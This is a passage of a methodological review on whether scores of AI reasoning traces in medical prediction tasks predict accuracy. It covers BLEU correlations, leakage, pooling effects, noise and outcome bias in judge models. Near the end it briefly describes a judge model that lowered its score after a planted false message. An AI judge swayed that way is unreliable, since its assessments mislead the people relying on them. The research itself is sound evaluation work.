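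The next table gives BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. Meditron, OpenBio and the plain Med42 are medical models that Hemadri and colleagues tested without further training. For the trained models, the last column gives figures for the versions trained on answers only.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | F1 with reasoning | F1 with direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 10.28 | 0.082 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
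| OpenBio | 13.08 | 0.172 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Med42 | 57.95 | 0.241 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.44 | 0.166 | – | 0.68 |
| Med42, trained with traces | 95.88 | 0.363 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Med42, traces and GRPO | 98.00 | 0.368 | 0.81 | – |
| Llama 3, trained with traces | 97.41 | 0.364 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3, traces and GRPO | 98.15 | 0.370 | 0.84 | – |

Pearson's coefficient for BLEU and F1 depends heavily on which rows go into it:

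| Models included | Number | Correlation of BLEU with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All with an F1 under reasoning prompts | 7 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus DeepSeek R1 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Only the models trained with traces | 4 | 0.53 |
| Only the untrained models, including DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 0.73 |

The correlation of 0.98 is too high to dismiss as chance, but the seven models are not independent evidence. Four of them share the same training data and reference traces, and they cluster at the high end of the plot, with BLEU above 95 and F1 between 0.81 and 0.84. That narrow range leaves little variation in F1 to explain. The coefficient of 0.53 among these four models is also very weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers give a coefficient at least that far from zero 47% of the time.

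DeepSeek R1 fits the correlation poorly. It has a higher F1 than Med42 (0.68 against 0.63) but a much lower BLEU (31 against 58). R1 also wrote the reference traces used as the standard, so one would expect it to resemble them better than Med42 does. Hemadri and colleagues do not explain why its BLEU is so low. Perhaps it writes differently when it doesn't have the outcome, or perhaps they prompted it differently in the test.

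Hemadri and colleagues list DeepSeek R1's F1 with the direct-answering results, and it may describe only one of the two outcomes. The model's precision of 0.62 and recall of 0.75 combine to give its reported F1 of 0.68, as they would for a single outcome. OpenBio's precision and recall under direct answering (0.74 and 0.61) would combine to give 0.67, but its reported F1 is 0.55, so that figure must be an average over both outcomes. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, used a test set from the same data in which about 45% of patients had died. At that death rate, DeepSeek R1's macro-F1 would still be about 0.68 if its figures describe deaths, but if they describe survivors it would be only about 0.60 and would no longer beat Med42's.

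The last column of the first table lets us compare BLEU scores for traces with F1 under direct answering. Five models have both scores: Meditron, OpenBio, Med42 and the two trained families before GRPO. Across these five, BLEU correlates with F1 at 0.98 under both reasoning prompts and direct answering. A trace cannot improve an answer that a model gives without writing one, so these models would show a strong correlation even if reasoning had no effect on their answers.

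### What could produce the pattern

The simplest explanation is that the same round of training raised both F1 and BLEU, whether or not the traces helped with the predictions. The trained models saw the outcomes of about 20,000 patients from the same hospital, which should make them better at predicting outcomes there. They also saw a DeepSeek R1 trace for each patient, which should make them better at writing like DeepSeek R1.

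Most of Med42's improvement did not require training on traces. Its F1 under direct answering was 0.62 before training, 0.77 after training on answers only, and 0.81 after training with traces. So 15 of the 19 points came from learning the task, and at most four came from reasoning. In the BLEU plot, however, the whole rise appears to accompany better reasoning, because the answers-only version has no traces to score.

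At the other end of the plot, Meditron and OpenBio gave no prediction under reasoning prompts for 1,911 and 1,854 patients respectively, each well over a third of the test set. Under direct answering, Meditron failed on only 28 and OpenBio on none. Hemadri and colleagues attribute the failures to short context limits and poor support for structured reasoning, but they do not explain how they scored the missing outputs. If a missing prediction counts as wrong and a missing trace gets a BLEU of zero, one failure lowers both scores. Meditron's average BERTScore of −0.306 suggests that much of its text was blank or broken, because random pairs of sentences would score roughly zero. Part of the correlation could therefore come from differences in whether models can follow the output format.

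### BLEU near 98 and ROUGE-L near 0.37

A BLEU of 98 would be extraordinary for free text. Neither the brevity penalty nor any of the four precisions can exceed 1, so for BLEU to reach 0.98, every one of the precisions must be at least

$$0.98^4 \approx 0.92$$

and the traces must be at least 98% as long as the references. At least 92% of the word pairs in the trained models' traces would then have to appear in the references, and the references could contain few word pairs that the traces lack. ROUGE-2, which is the F1 for word pairs, would have to be about 0.9. Hemadri and colleagues report 0.31 for the same model. Under the usual definitions, with one reference per patient, these two numbers cannot both be right.

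One possible explanation is that their program compared each trace with the references for many patients instead of only the reference for the same patient. A common phrase would then nearly always match one of them. If something like this happened, BLEU measures how well a model has learned DeepSeek R1's stock phrases and hardly measures whether it reasons correctly about the patient.

In the lung cancer case, both trained models whose traces Hemadri and colleagues print make the mistake about radiation therapy in exactly the same words, "absence of radiation/investigational therapies". The untrained Med42 also makes the mistake, but in different words, so the training did not create it. The shared wording looks like a stock phrase from the reference traces. If so, it would raise BLEU under pooled references even though it is false for this patient.

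The correlation does not depend on the suspicious BLEU scores. ROUGE-L gives a higher coefficient of 0.997 across the seven models, and 0.45 within the four trained ones. A calculation error is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation, but ROUGE-L also measures resemblance to the reference traces, so replacing BLEU with it does not separate reasoning from style.

### Treatment dates and the survival clock

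The models' inputs also contain a clue to survival that requires no clinical reasoning. The lung cancer patient's record gives her chemotherapy as "Days: 20-819". In MSK-CHORD, survival runs from the patient's first sequenced tumour sample to death or last contact, according to file comments quoted by Andi L. (2026) in *MSK-CHORD overall survival*, a post on a forum for users of the data. Andi L. asked whether the treatment dates count from the same day. If they do, the patient had survived 27 months by day 819 of her record, and the model's prediction of 33 months is only six months above that minimum. Her radiation therapy is at day −1135, which fits a count from sequencing better than one from diagnosis, since patients rarely have radiation three years before a diagnosis.

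Researchers who predict survival have a standard way to prevent this. They choose a prediction time, called a landmark, and give the model only what was on record by then. *MultiSigBERT* (2026) uses this method for cancer patients and includes only those still under observation at the landmark. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues leave the dates out of their MSK-CHORD summaries and instead note whether a patient has had earlier treatment. Hemadri and colleagues describe no such cut-off. Their trained models could learn from about 20,000 examples that late treatment dates go with long survival, whereas the untrained models had to infer this without those examples. This difference may explain part of the trained models' lead in accuracy.

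The months also measure survival time only for patients who have died. For patients still alive, they measure how long the hospital has followed them. *DynSurvX* (2026), which models breast cancer patients from the same dataset, treats living patients as censored, meaning that they survived for at least the recorded time. Hemadri and colleagues describe no adjustment for censoring. Without one, a woman who was well when the hospital last saw her at six months is treated as having survived only six months. A model that sensibly predicts ten years for her is then counted as wrong by 114 months, so better clinical reasoning could make such errors larger.

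This may help explain why the predicted months are so poor. Hemadri and colleagues also report a root mean squared error of 32.4 months for their best model. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight. The figures that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues give for their MSK-CHORD test patients imply a mean of about 32 months and a standard deviation of about 25. Predicting 32 months for everyone would therefore give a root mean squared error of about 25 months, well below that of the best trained model.

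That comparison assumes that both teams used the same survival times. Hemadri and colleagues describe theirs as months "post treatment", and times counted from a different starting point could be more spread out. But they report no such simple baseline and no results from a conventional survival model, so their tables don't show whether any of the language models predicts months usefully. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, an agent passes the survival prediction task on MSK-CHORD only if it beats two conventional survival models on all three measures. One of these models is the random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that such a forest ranked patients by risk better than GPT-5.6 Sol did for all five cancers, although GPT-5.6 Sol had no training on these patients.

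### The gain from training with traces

The strongest evidence that training on reasoning traces helps comes from comparing versions of the same base model. Llama 3 had an F1 of 0.77 after training on answers only and 0.83 after training with traces. Its precision rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and its recall from 0.77 to 0.82. Med42's F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.81. Both versions of each model also trained on the same hospital's patients, so differences in general ability between base models cannot explain the gains. Chance in which patients were in the test set is also an unlikely explanation, because with about 4,990 patients it moves F1 by only about 0.01. This evidence is much stronger than the correlation, and it doesn't depend on BLEU.

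The study by Hemadri and colleagues still does not show that reasoning about a patient improves the prediction. It used one fixed random seed, so we don't know how much F1 varies between training runs. The traces also gave the models far more text to learn from, including some of DeepSeek R1's medical knowledge. A model might benefit from that knowledge in training even if the trace it writes for a new patient has no effect on its answer. GRPO added only one point to F1 for Llama 3 and nothing for Med42.

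Other results got worse with reasoning. Hemadri and colleagues write that reasoning prompts consistently improve the prediction of survival status, but F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.42 for Meditron and from 0.55 to 0.52 for OpenBio, perhaps because of their many missing outputs. The mean absolute error in months rose for four of the five models that they tested both ways:

| Model | Error with direct answering (months) | Error with reasoning (months) |
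|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 30.36 | 35.38 |
| OpenBio | 28.86 | 30.05 |
| Med42 | 28.90 | 29.27 |
| Med42, trained | 22.91 | 23.69 |
| Llama 3, trained | 24.05 | 24.01 |

The trained models improved clearly on this measure only after GRPO, to 22.30 months for Med42 and 22.00 for Llama 3. According to the abstract, reasoning prompts reduced this error by 12%, but the largest reduction in the table for any one base model is 8.5%, for Llama 3, and it required GRPO as well as traces. It is odd that learning to reason about prognosis would help a model predict whether a patient died but not how long the patient lived. The follow-up times of living patients may explain this, since a model can't work out from clinical reasoning when a patient last visited the hospital.

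Hemadri and colleagues ran no external test; they split patients from a single hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, into training and test groups. These patients are also a selected group within that hospital. As *CBFB mutations predict endocrine therapy benefit in estrogen receptor–positive breast cancer* points out, people enter MSK-CHORD only if they live long enough for doctors to sequence their tumour. The results therefore give no direct evidence about patients who die before sequencing, or about patients at hospitals that sequence fewer tumours.

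Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also obtained a second group of patients from 51 hospitals of the Providence network in seven American states. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error for lung cancer was 2.35 years on the MSK-CHORD patients and 4.70 years on the Providence patients. The random survival forest's error also roughly doubled, from 2.17 to 4.32 years, even though they had trained a separate forest on each group. The two datasets measure survival from different events and follow patients for different lengths of time, so much of the increase probably comes from the data rather than from a failure of the language model to generalise.

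## Comparing models or comparing cases

The correlation of 0.98 in *OncoReason* is a between-model correlation, because each data point was a whole model. Such a correlation might help a hospital choose between models. A clinician judging a single answer needs a case-level correlation, which relates the trace scores of one model's answers to whether each answer was right. The between-model correlation can be perfect even when the case-level correlation is zero.

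### How pooling creates or hides a correlation

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 cases, and a judge model gives every reasoning trace a high or low score.

| | High-score cases | Right | Low-score cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 68 (85%) | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Model B | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Pooled | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 65 (65%) |

The score does not predict accuracy within either model. Model A is right 85% of the time and model B 60% of the time, whether the trace scores high or low. When a researcher pools the 200 cases, the high-scoring ones are 15 points more accurate, but only because most of them come from model A. A clinician who uses model B and relies on the pooled figures would put 80% confidence in a high-scoring answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

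A standard identity separates the two sources of the pooled association. Let $S$ be 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one, let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $M$ be the model:

$$\text{Cov}(S, Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(S, Y \mid M)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid M],\ \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M]\big)$$

The first term is the average covariance within models, which is zero here. The second term is the covariance between the models' average scores (0.8 and 0.2) and their accuracies (0.85 and 0.60), which is 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375. This term accounts for the entire pooled correlation of 0.17.

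Pooling can also hide a score's usefulness. Suppose model C is accurate but terse, so most of its traces score low, while model D is less accurate and writes at length.

| | High-score cases | Right | Low-score cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Model D | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Pooled | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Within each model, accuracy is now 20 points higher for cases with high scores. The pooled data show no association between score and accuracy, and the between-model correlation is negative because the model with the lower average score is more accurate.

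Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, provide a real example in which comparing models and comparing cases give different results, although it uses the length of the trace instead of a quality score. They amplified internal features of a small reasoning model that are most active around words typical of reasoning. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% with mild amplification and 58.9% with strong amplification, while the average trace grew from 1,682 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,886 and 2,912. The amplified versions also wrote more and scored higher on two other question sets, although the gain in accuracy on one of them could be due to chance. Across the individual questions within each version, Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and accuracy, even though comparing the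 versions might suggest that longer reasoning goes with better answers.

### MedThink-Bench at both levels

MedThink-Bench, which includes physician-written reference steps, provides evidence from comparisons of both models and cases. Zhou and colleagues drew its 500 questions from ten public datasets, covering ten fields that include pathology, pharmacology, prognosis and ethics. They had twelve models reason through each question before answering it. Besides the three versions of step coverage, they computed five text-similarity measures, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

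The automated scores differed greatly in how well they matched the experts:

| Score | Correlation with the experts' scores | Agreement with the experts' ranking of models (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with reference steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without reference steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity measures | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.88 means that the judge with reference steps put about 62 pairs in the same order as the experts. The judge without the steps matched the experts on about 35, compared with 33 expected from guessing. Med42-70B had the highest average BERTScore, but the experts rated its reasoning lowest of the twelve models.

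Zhou and colleagues correlated each score with accuracy. The average coefficient was 0.462 for the judge with reference steps and 0.436 for the experts. The coefficients for the other scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.40. They do not say explicitly whether these correlations are across models or across questions, but they are almost certainly case-level correlations, computed across questions within each model and then averaged over the models. A correlation across the twelve models would give only one coefficient for each score, with nothing to average. Zhou and colleagues also define a reasoning score and a right-or-wrong mark for every question, and in the preprint they say that the matching analysis of agreement with experts used the traces of one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

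Correlations across cases within a single model are more relevant to a clinician than a correlation across models would be, because differences in general ability between models cannot produce them. They are moderate, since a coefficient of 0.46 means that the score accounts for about a fifth of the variance in whether answers are right. If half the answers are right and the scores are roughly normal, the average right answer scores about one standard deviation above the average wrong one, and the two sets of scores overlap substantially.

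Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. In one question, a man develops pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke, and the model must name the most likely microorganism. Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified a bacterial infection acquired in hospital, but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* instead of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Its trace scored 2/3 because it missed the step stating that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. When the last reference step practically gives the answer, a model that answers wrongly will nearly always miss that step.

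Between models, the picture was quite different. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, but its reasoning scored lower than that of two much less accurate models:

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning score (judge with reference steps) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.2% | below both models listed here |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 49.0% | 0.737 (second of twelve) |
| MedGemma-27B | 38.4% | 0.769 (first of twelve) |

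These three models follow the same pattern as models C and D. Within each model, reasoning scores correlate positively with accuracy, but the models with higher reasoning scores are less accurate. Zhou and colleagues picked these three to illustrate a discrepancy, so they are not enough to show that the correlation across all twelve models is negative. Still, a hospital choosing by reasoning score could end up with a model that is right 38% of the time when one that is right 69% of the time was available.

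Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. Wrong answers can earn partial credit for reasoning, as in the pneumonia case, and right answers can follow from flawed reasoning. Terse writing could also contribute, since step coverage gives no credit for steps that a model takes but doesn't write down. Some of MedGemma-27B's right answers may also have gone uncounted, because Zhou and colleagues used fixed text patterns to extract the final answers. A model that formats its answers unusually could score lower on accuracy without losing credit for reasoning.

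Because the questions were public, the models might have seen them in training. To check, Zhou and colleagues had each model answer every question once without randomness and 50 times with some. They counted a question as probably memorised if any of the 50 outputs was nearly identical to the one produced without randomness. This test flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B, 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, and no more than 7.6% for any other tested model. On 200 questions that passed the test, the reasoning scores hardly changed, but the accuracy of MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B fell notably.

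Memorising an answer can therefore raise accuracy without improving the trace, which would weaken a real correlation between the two. Memorisation can't explain MedGemma-27B's low accuracy, which was even lower on the clean questions. Whether it helped o3 is unknown, because the check requires control over the randomness of the output, which o3 does not allow.

### Reasoning errors in right and wrong answers

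A researcher can count the mistakes in each trace instead of giving it an overall score. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4, a model now several generations old, in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They took diagnosis questions from American medical licensing exams, removed the answer options, and prompted GPT-4 to list possible diagnoses before settling on one. Two physicians then counted the false or illogical statements in the first 100 traces, without seeing the questions, the correct answers or the grades.

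At least one such statement appeared in 65% of the traces with wrong answers and 18% of those with right answers. Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.82 errors per trace for wrong answers and 0.11 for right ones. The two figures for right answers cannot both be correct if they count the same thing, because if 18% of traces contain an error, the average must be at least 0.18 errors per trace. The difference between right and wrong answers is large whichever figure is wrong.

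GPT-4 answered 78% of the full test correctly with this prompt. If it also answered 78 of these 100 questions correctly, then about 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones had a visible error in the trace. An answer would have had a 50% chance of being right if its trace had a visible error, and an 89% chance (64 of 72) if it did not. That difference would be useful to a clinician, though about one in nine answers without a visible error would still be wrong.

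The blinding prevented the physicians from marking down traces just because they ended in the wrong answer. But it was incomplete, because each trace still contained GPT-4's diagnosis and the findings it mentioned. A physician who thought the diagnosis didn't fit may have looked harder for an error.

Savage and colleagues also compared prompts. GPT-4 was 78% accurate when asked to reason like a doctor making a differential diagnosis and 76% accurate with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a difference well within chance. For the older GPT-3.5, the same change lowered accuracy from 46% to 38%. Errors in the traces were associated with wrong answers, but making the reasoning more doctor-like did not improve accuracy. A trace score that rewards doctor-like reasoning could therefore miss an association with accuracy that a count of errors would find.

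Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, found a similar association in real patient records, again with GPT-4. They first read 600 responses to notes about breast and pancreatic cancer and sorted the errors into nine types. Three of these matter most here:

- *Anchoring bias:* the model puts too much weight on one piece of information.
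- *Confirmation bias:* the model doesn't check whether the information it uses really supports its answer.
- *Stark omission:* the model ignores information it needs.

They then applied the scheme to 822 responses to notes about 24 men with prostate cancer, after removing the doctors' own assessments and plans from the notes. Of these, 487 recommended what to do next. Two blinded clinicians rated each recommendation from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal) and compared it with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Recommendations with reasoning errors had lower ratings (p < 0.0001) and departed from the guidelines more often. Anchoring bias, confirmation bias and stark omission were the errors most strongly linked to the lowest ratings.

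This evidence compares cases within a single model, using the kind of text that clinicians use, and the five-point rating distinguishes harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. But the p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the 487 recommendations concern only 24 patients and recommendations about the same man are not independent. The people who labelled the reasoning could also see the recommendation it led to, so a bad recommendation may have made them look harder for errors. Metastatic cases had some of the riskiest recommendations, so harder cases may have produced both the reasoning errors and the low ratings.

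### Resemblance between traces

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) found that two models' reasoning about a case was about as similar when both were right as when both were wrong, which might seem to contradict these studies. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, diagnosed 50 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three different prompts. GPT-5.4 then converted each of the 750 reasoning traces into a graph, in which the nodes are mostly findings and diagnoses and the links show relations such as a finding supporting or counting against a diagnosis. A program compared the graphs of different models' traces for the same case. The average similarity was 0.488 for the 738 pairs in which both models were right and 0.484 for the 374 pairs in which both were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

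These numbers measure how much two traces resemble each other, not how good either one is. Two models can reach the right diagnosis by different sound routes or make the same mistake for the same reason. Patel's result would be possible even if every right answer came with excellent reasoning and every wrong answer with terrible reasoning. Pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong might have been more informative, but Patel does not report their similarity. Five models form ten pairs, so 50 cases and three prompts should give 1,500 pairs, of which 388 would be mixed in this way.

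The measure is also not very sensitive to clinical content. Two graphs that GPT-5.4 extracted from the same trace had an average similarity of 0.825, but graphs with randomly shuffled labels still reached 0.466, not far below 0.488 and 0.484. The similarity score is a weighted average of five components, two of which describe only the form of the graph. When Patel broke down the score for traces about different cases, these two accounted for about 89% of the similarity, while shared findings and diagnoses accounted for about 0.3%. This probably explains why a model's traces were hardly more alike for clinically similar cases (0.475) than for dissimilar ones (0.472). Patel therefore presents the result as evidence against *detectable* consistency in reasoning, and does not claim that none exists.

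### How noise hides a real association

A weak case-level correlation can mean that trace quality and accuracy have little to do with each other, or that the researcher measured one of them badly. Suppose that the score $x$ that a trace receives is its true quality $t$ plus a random error $e$, which is unrelated to $t$ and to whether the answer is right. The reliability $\rho$ of the score is the share of its variance that comes from true quality:

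$$x = t + e, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{Var}(t)}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

The error adds nothing to the covariance with accuracy $y$, but it does increase the variance of the score. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\text{Cov}(t, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)\,\text{Var}(y)}} = r_{ty}\sqrt{\rho}$$

With a reliability of 0.43, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √0.43, or about 0.33. Patel estimated the 0.43 for the part of the graph measure that covers only clinical content, by extracting ten traces twice and averaging the similarity between the two extractions. This is only a rough stand-in for $\rho$, which is a ratio of variances. The full measure has a reliability of 0.825, which would reduce a correlation of 0.5 only to 0.45, but as we have seen, much of what it measures so reliably is the form of the graph rather than its clinical content.

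Automated scores of reasoning errors can be very noisy. In the study by Kenaston and colleagues, the human annotators agreed well, with a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.85. Three judge models then applied the same scheme to the breast and pancreatic cancer responses. Of 120 responses in which the humans had found an error, each judge classified only 25% to 35% correctly. Asking the judges about each type of error separately raised the best judge's figure to 44%. A researcher who used these judges to test whether anchoring bias predicts bad advice might find almost no association, even though the association is clear in the human labels.

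A model's average score over 500 cases has 1/500 of the random-error variance of a single score, so a correlation across models can be strong even when individual scores are noisy. This is another reason a correlation across models may look much stronger than one across cases, even if the same association holds at both levels. Averaging does not remove systematic error, though, such as a judge's preference for one model's style on every case.

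Errors in the answer key have a similar effect because they make the measure of accuracy noisy. Liu and colleagues examined all 63 of the 1,273 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong and looked up the originals in their source question banks. Fourteen needed a figure that MedQA leaves out. Another twelve had ambiguities that the question banks have since corrected. One of these describes a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur, and the official answer is a deletion on chromosome 22. The corrected version adds that she has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, a classic sign of that condition. Without this detail, a model could reasonably argue that her mother's alcohol consumption was the cause, earn a high trace score, and still be marked wrong.

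These 26 questions are only 2% of the test but 41% of o1's apparent errors, and a correlation between trace scores and accuracy depends heavily on the errors. Suppose that the traces for all 26 score about as well as those for right answers. The average gap in score between "right" and "wrong" answers then shrinks to 37/63, or 59%, of its true size. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.38. With a score reliability of 0.43 as well, it would appear as 0.25:

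| Source of noise | How a true correlation of 0.5 appears |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Score reliability of 0.825 | 0.45 |
| Flawed questions, as in o1's MedQA results | 0.38 |
| Score reliability of 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Flawed questions and score reliability of 0.43 | 0.25 |

Liu and colleagues audited only the questions that o1 got wrong, so they did not count any flawed questions on which its answer happened to match the key. Such matches would add further noise. Newer models do not reliably notice flawed questions either. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in only 6 of the 26 questions.

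### Few models and narrow ranges

Researchers who compare models usually have few of them, which leaves a between-model correlation very uncertain. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence intervals are:

| Data points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 models | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 12 models | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 500 cases | 0.43 to 0.56 |

With twelve models, a correlation coefficient has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of that size will fail to find a significant correlation about six times in ten. These calculations are optimistic because they treat the models as independent. Two of the twelve in MedThink-Bench, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, come from the same developer and probably share much of their training. Scoring more cases makes each model's average more precise but doesn't increase the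 number of models.

A narrow range of scores can weaken a correlation too, but not always. Dividing every score by ten leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged, so the fact that average BERTScores in MedThink-Bench ran only from 0.55 to 0.63 is not a problem in itself. The trouble comes when the real differences in quality are small compared with everything else that affects accuracy. This happens when a researcher tests only models that are already good, or when a lenient judge gives almost every trace a high mark. If selection reduces the spread of scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was and leaves the underlying relation unchanged, a correlation $r$ becomes

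$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28. By the same formula, widening the spread raises the correlation. A researcher can therefore get a much higher correlation by adding a few very weak models, even though the score is no better at separating the good models from each other.

At the case level, the range can be narrow because the score is coarse. For a question with three required steps, like the one about pneumonia, step coverage can take only four values. Many right and wrong answers will then have the same score, and no analysis of that score can separate them.

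## Keeping the correct answer out of the score

Answer leakage can produce a correlation between trace scores and accuracy where none exists. It happens when knowledge of the correct answer affects the trace score, so that the score partly measures whether the model's answer was right. Correlating that score with accuracy then partly means correlating accuracy with itself. The answer can enter the score through the reference trace, the judge, or the conclusion stated in the trace being scored.

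### References that contain the answer

When a reference is written with the answer already known, as DeepSeek R1's were for *OncoReason*, its last step often states that answer. A trace then gains or loses credit for that step depending on whether its own answer matches, as in the pneumonia question.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each reference has four steps and that the fourth states the answer. A model covers each of the first three steps 60% of the time, independently, whether its answer is right or wrong, so its reasoning before the conclusion has nothing to do with its accuracy. Traces with right answers still get an average step coverage of (1.8 + 1)/4 = 0.70, and traces with wrong answers get 1.8/4 = 0.45. If half the answers are right, the correlation between coverage and correctness is

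$$r = \frac{0.25 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.045 + (0.25 \times 0.5)^2}} \approx 0.51$$

where 0.045 is the variance of coverage among traces with the same result. The AUROC is 0.78. The average case-level correlation in MedThink-Bench was 0.46, so one leaked step in four would be enough to produce a correlation of that size. We don't know how many of its reference traces end by stating the answer.

Leaving the last step out of the calculation reduces the correlation in this example to zero. The answer is harder to remove from real references, because someone who knows that the patient died will tend to mention the liver metastases and leave out the good kidney function.

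*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how a reference answer affects a judge's accuracy. In one task, a judge had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. In another task, a judge given a reference instead of the source article did no better than one given neither, and the reference led it to mark correct sentences as errors. A judge could likewise mark down a clinical trace that takes a sound route the expert didn't think of.

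### Judges who know how the case ended

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker could not have known the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues had 692 people read about a man with a heart condition and a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. When a physician had decided to operate, participants rated the decision an average of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, on a scale from −3 to 3. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

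Knowing the outcome also influences how experts in clinical reasoning score it. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six case descriptions. In one, a trainee treats shortness of breath as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The two versions of this case are identical until the patient recovers in one and deteriorates in the other. Across the six cases, the trainees scored 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark was 6, so the average score was a pass after a good outcome and a fail after a bad one. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process and hardly any mentioned the outcome, so someone reading the comments would have thought the supervisors were assessing the reasoning.

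Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues in which physicians found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Savage and colleagues blinded their physicians to guard against this kind of bias. The bias may be weaker when the reasoning is clearly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases, but not in the fourth, where the care was excellent.

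*BiasScope* (2026) uses the term "fallacy-oversight bias" for a judge model's tendency to focus on whether the conclusion is correct and overlook errors in the reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested nine models for this bias with mathematical solutions. They took correct solutions and shuffled the steps, deleted a step, removed a premise from the problem, or made the argument circular, but left the answer valid. The models marked between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of these solutions as flawed. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model caught at least 97%. A group of 195 people caught 75% of the solutions with flawed reasoning and valid answers, more than most of the models did.

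The solutions with wrong answers also contained different mistakes, which may have been easier to spot. Sun and colleagues therefore took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the rest unchanged. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to "invalid". These rates overstate the effect on an average solution, because they cover only flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The new answer also no longer followed from the steps before it, so some of the changed verdicts were reasonable. But the original flaws were present in both versions, and the models rejected these solutions only when the final answer was wrong.

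Even partial information about the result can make a score seem more predictive than it is. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues had a judge score 1,255 records of AI agents writing tests for faulty software. A test succeeded if it failed on the faulty code for the right reason and passed once the fault was fixed. When the judge was given only the record, its scores predicted success with an AUROC of 0.728. When it was also told whether the test had run and failed on the faulty code, the AUROC rose to 0.831, although only 29% of the tests that ran and failed were successful. Showing the judge the correct repair added only 0.016, which could be chance. In a survival study, a note that the patient later entered a hospice might inflate the AUROC in the same way as the test result did.

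Telling a judge to ignore such information is unlikely to be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges that can see an earlier score for the same work. It tests remedies on only one model and one task, where neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. One had received a false message from a supposed expert saying the work had failed, and it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99.

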